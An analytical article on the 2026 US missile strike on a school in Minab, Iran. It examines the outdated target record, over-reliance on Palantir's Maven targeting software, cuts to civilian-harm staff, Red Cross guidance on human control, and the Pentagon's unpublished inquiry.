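Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School on 28 February. Counts of the dead differ slightly. In April, the local prosecutor put the number at 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Another UN document, from July, cited information that at least 168 people had died.

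The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But according to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

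Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises what they said. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The site changed, but the American record of it did not:

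| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A fence goes up between the building and the military base |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances are complete |
| 2018 | A commercial satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | American analysts note the changes in a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| February 2026 | The main database still lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |

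Defense One (2026) attributes the date of the fence to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the intelligence, apparently missed the change.

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other details, because an image of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. The image may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the building without anybody recognising it as a school.

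Several groups review a proposed target, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Investigators found that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. If the reviewers all relied on the same database entry, their agreement added little evidence that the label was correct, just as the Patriot crew in 2003 gained little by checking the missing radio reply a second time.

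The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went "beyond negligence". The finding isn't binding, but it focuses the legal question on how the United States checked the target, where the evidence is strongest.

### What AI did, and what nobody has established

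In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed people rather than AI. Six months later, Bloomberg reported that investigators saw over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. The two accounts are compatible, because relying too much on a machine is a human mistake. The public evidence on the narrower questions is uneven:

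| Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Did AI create the false record? | Nothing suggests it; the label was years old |
| Did Maven process the site? | Yes, and it was among the sites recommended for the first day, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Did AI decide to strike the school? | No report says so, and Pentagon policy requires people to select targets |
| Why did Maven recommend the site? | Unknown |
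| Did a language model play any part? | Unknown |
| Would a slower process without Maven have caught the error? | Unknown |

Some staff at Central Command thought that Maven, the command software that merges intelligence from many sources, would flag outdated or inconsistent information. Bloomberg could not establish why they thought so. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. But two people familiar with the company's contracts said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

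If that is what happened, it was an unusual error of omission. Normally a system has an alarm that fails to go off, but here some officers seem to have been reassured by the lack of a warning when Maven had no check that could have produced one. Palantir's defence may be contractually sound, but it leaves open whether anyone at the company or the Pentagon had told users plainly what Maven did not check.

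AI may also have contributed by making a very large first wave possible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. If two in every 1,000 target records are out of date in a way that would endanger civilians, a force that works through 1,000 targets at 50 a day will hit the first of those two after about a week, on average. It can then stop and recheck the remaining 650 or so. A force that strikes all 1,000 on the first day will hit both before it can discover the errors.

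The risks of a slower campaign are a reason to strike missile sites quickly, but a much weaker reason to strike every building on the list in one day. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a delay of weeks would have given Iran time to disperse its missiles and fire them.

### Two kinds of check

The check that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship would probably have failed in Minab. The chatbot's claim about the ship was wrong, and officers could discover this by checking the underlying intelligence. But the database entry for the school was itself wrong, so an officer who compared Maven's recommendation with it would have found that they matched. To find the error, someone had to compare the entry with the building, by looking at a recent image or searching for public information about it. Officials in the inquiry agreed that the building operated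 openly as a school.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists assess the risks to civilians around a target. Hegseth cut their number by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site, and no rule required one to. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, or two weeks of twelve-hour days. Ten people could do it in under 17 hours each. Central Command's one remaining specialist could hardly have carried out such a review, which might still have missed the school.

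The cuts are only part of the explanation, because targeting expertise was scarce long before Hegseth took office and the analysts' 2019 note went astray under earlier leaders. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that he could barely fill such posts in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

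### The case for speed

Hegseth announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" in January 2026, at most seven weeks before the war. It aimed to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. A memo quoted by Hindustan Times promised to put leading American models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at every classification level. Officials worry that China will pull ahead if the United States hesitates. Cooper argues more practically that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds, so American forces can move before an enemy reacts.

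That reasoning is persuasive for a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but not for a school, which stays where it is. The military had nearly nine years after the walls went up to correct its record, and yearly rechecks of every fixed site would have taken no time on the eve of war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, similarly distinguished for Bloomberg between targets that appear during a fight and those planned in advance, especially when a country chooses when to start. Officials said the collapse of talks with Iran had squeezed the final review into days, but that is a reason to have checked earlier.

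Giving three million people a chatbot also means that more answers have to be checked, which the strategy's publicised aims do not address. If one in a hundred of them asked a question with operational consequences each week, and one answer in 10,000 were false, alarming and convincing, there would be three false alarms a week like the one about the ship. These rates are invented, and better models would lower the second, but the number of checkers has to grow with the number of questions.

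Witnesses raised the same worry in Congress on 16 September, two days before CNN's story. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments give this warning some support, since a time limit made volunteers worse at working out the right answer themselves.

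The International Committee of the Red Cross had set out what adequate human control would require before the war, in its comments on a study that it commissioned, ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. It accepts that software can help commanders weigh all the available information, as the law obliges them to do. It does not call for a ban. Its main recommendations are:

- People must make the legal judgements, such as whether a building is a lawful target.
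- Users must be able to understand an output, challenge it and disregard it.
- Users must be able to check the output against another source.
- Commanders must keep enough time for deliberation.

The Red Cross warns that a system which merges many steps into one output can reduce a person to a "rubber stamp" who can only approve or reject it. It adds that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to meet the legal duty to assess a target. The Minab strike shows that any additional source needs to be independent of the first. The reviewers had a database, a map and a software recommendation, but all three carried the same old label.

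The Red Cross does not say how much time is "enough", and a commander could reasonably complain that this is the hard part. It does point out that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian deaths, citing a guide on preventing civilian casualties that the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned published in 2016, ten years before the strike.

Cooper says that humans always make the final decision on what to strike, and Pentagon officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own. Nothing public contradicts this for Minab. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also believes that a person made the final call, though this is his own assessment. But the better-informed critics do not claim that Maven chose the target on its own, and a person can approve every strike and still be relying on a wrong record. Hindustan Times' *US military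 AI blunder* reports a complaint from one of CNN's sources that the military has no real guidance on how a human in the loop is supposed to prevent civilian deaths.

### Changes since the strike

Central Command has learned some lessons about targeting. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made since February. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. Analysts also get more open-source information, and the command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

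These changes are sensible, and the new flags address the fault directly. They also give staff more reason to trust records that Maven doesn't flag, as reliable alarms tend to do. Central Command has not published a test of this risk. It could run one by giving Maven a mix of accurate records and old records of sites that have since become schools or clinics, then counting how many of the old ones it flags.

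Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from a target list but nobody changes the underlying entry, the school can return on a later list. That would be adaptation without organisational learning. Something similar happened in 2019, when analysts noticed the changes at Minab but their knowledge stayed in a separate system. Officials in the inquiry said they were examining why nobody had updated the entry.

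The institutions that should preserve such lessons were already weak. In May 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the civilian-harm effort had lost staff, that its data platform had no funding and that its steering committee had lapsed. Losing the platform may harm learning the most, because a shared record of past harm could remain after the people who compiled it leave. The corrective steps Bloomberg has since described cover software and target reviews, but not restoring the lost posts. In October, Central Command hosted a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and some allies, which could produce good ideas but would not replace the work of reviewing targets.

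*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, goes further and calls for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. It notes that no such rule exists, although Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. A complete halt in the middle of a war would be hard to accept, and an enemy could try to trigger one with a false report. A narrower rule seems workable. After a strike like the one on Minab, the command could suspend attacks on fixed sites whose records nobody had confirmed in the past year, and continue the rest. It would then also be questioning the assumption behind the whole target list that an old label remains correct until somebody objects.

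### The unpublished report

Outsiders cannot yet judge how deep the learning goes. The Pentagon began its inquiry in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told colleagues they would withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was continuing. The elections were on 3 November, and no report had appeared by early December.

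Nine months is not unusually long; Britain took fourteen to publish its summary on the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down. A command can also act on an unpublished report, as Central Command seems to have done. But other American commands and NATO also use Maven, and Poland has just chosen it. Their officers may hold the same mistaken belief about what the software checks, and a public account would be the easiest way to correct it. The Pentagon has not even publicly confirmed the ship incident, so analysts at other commands have no official account to learn from.

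A provision in the House defence bill, introduced by the California Democrat Sara Jacobs, would give the Pentagon 30 days after the investigation is complete to send the final Minab report to the armed services committee. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by continuing to describe the inquiry as ongoing. The Senate's draft contains similar language, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in October.
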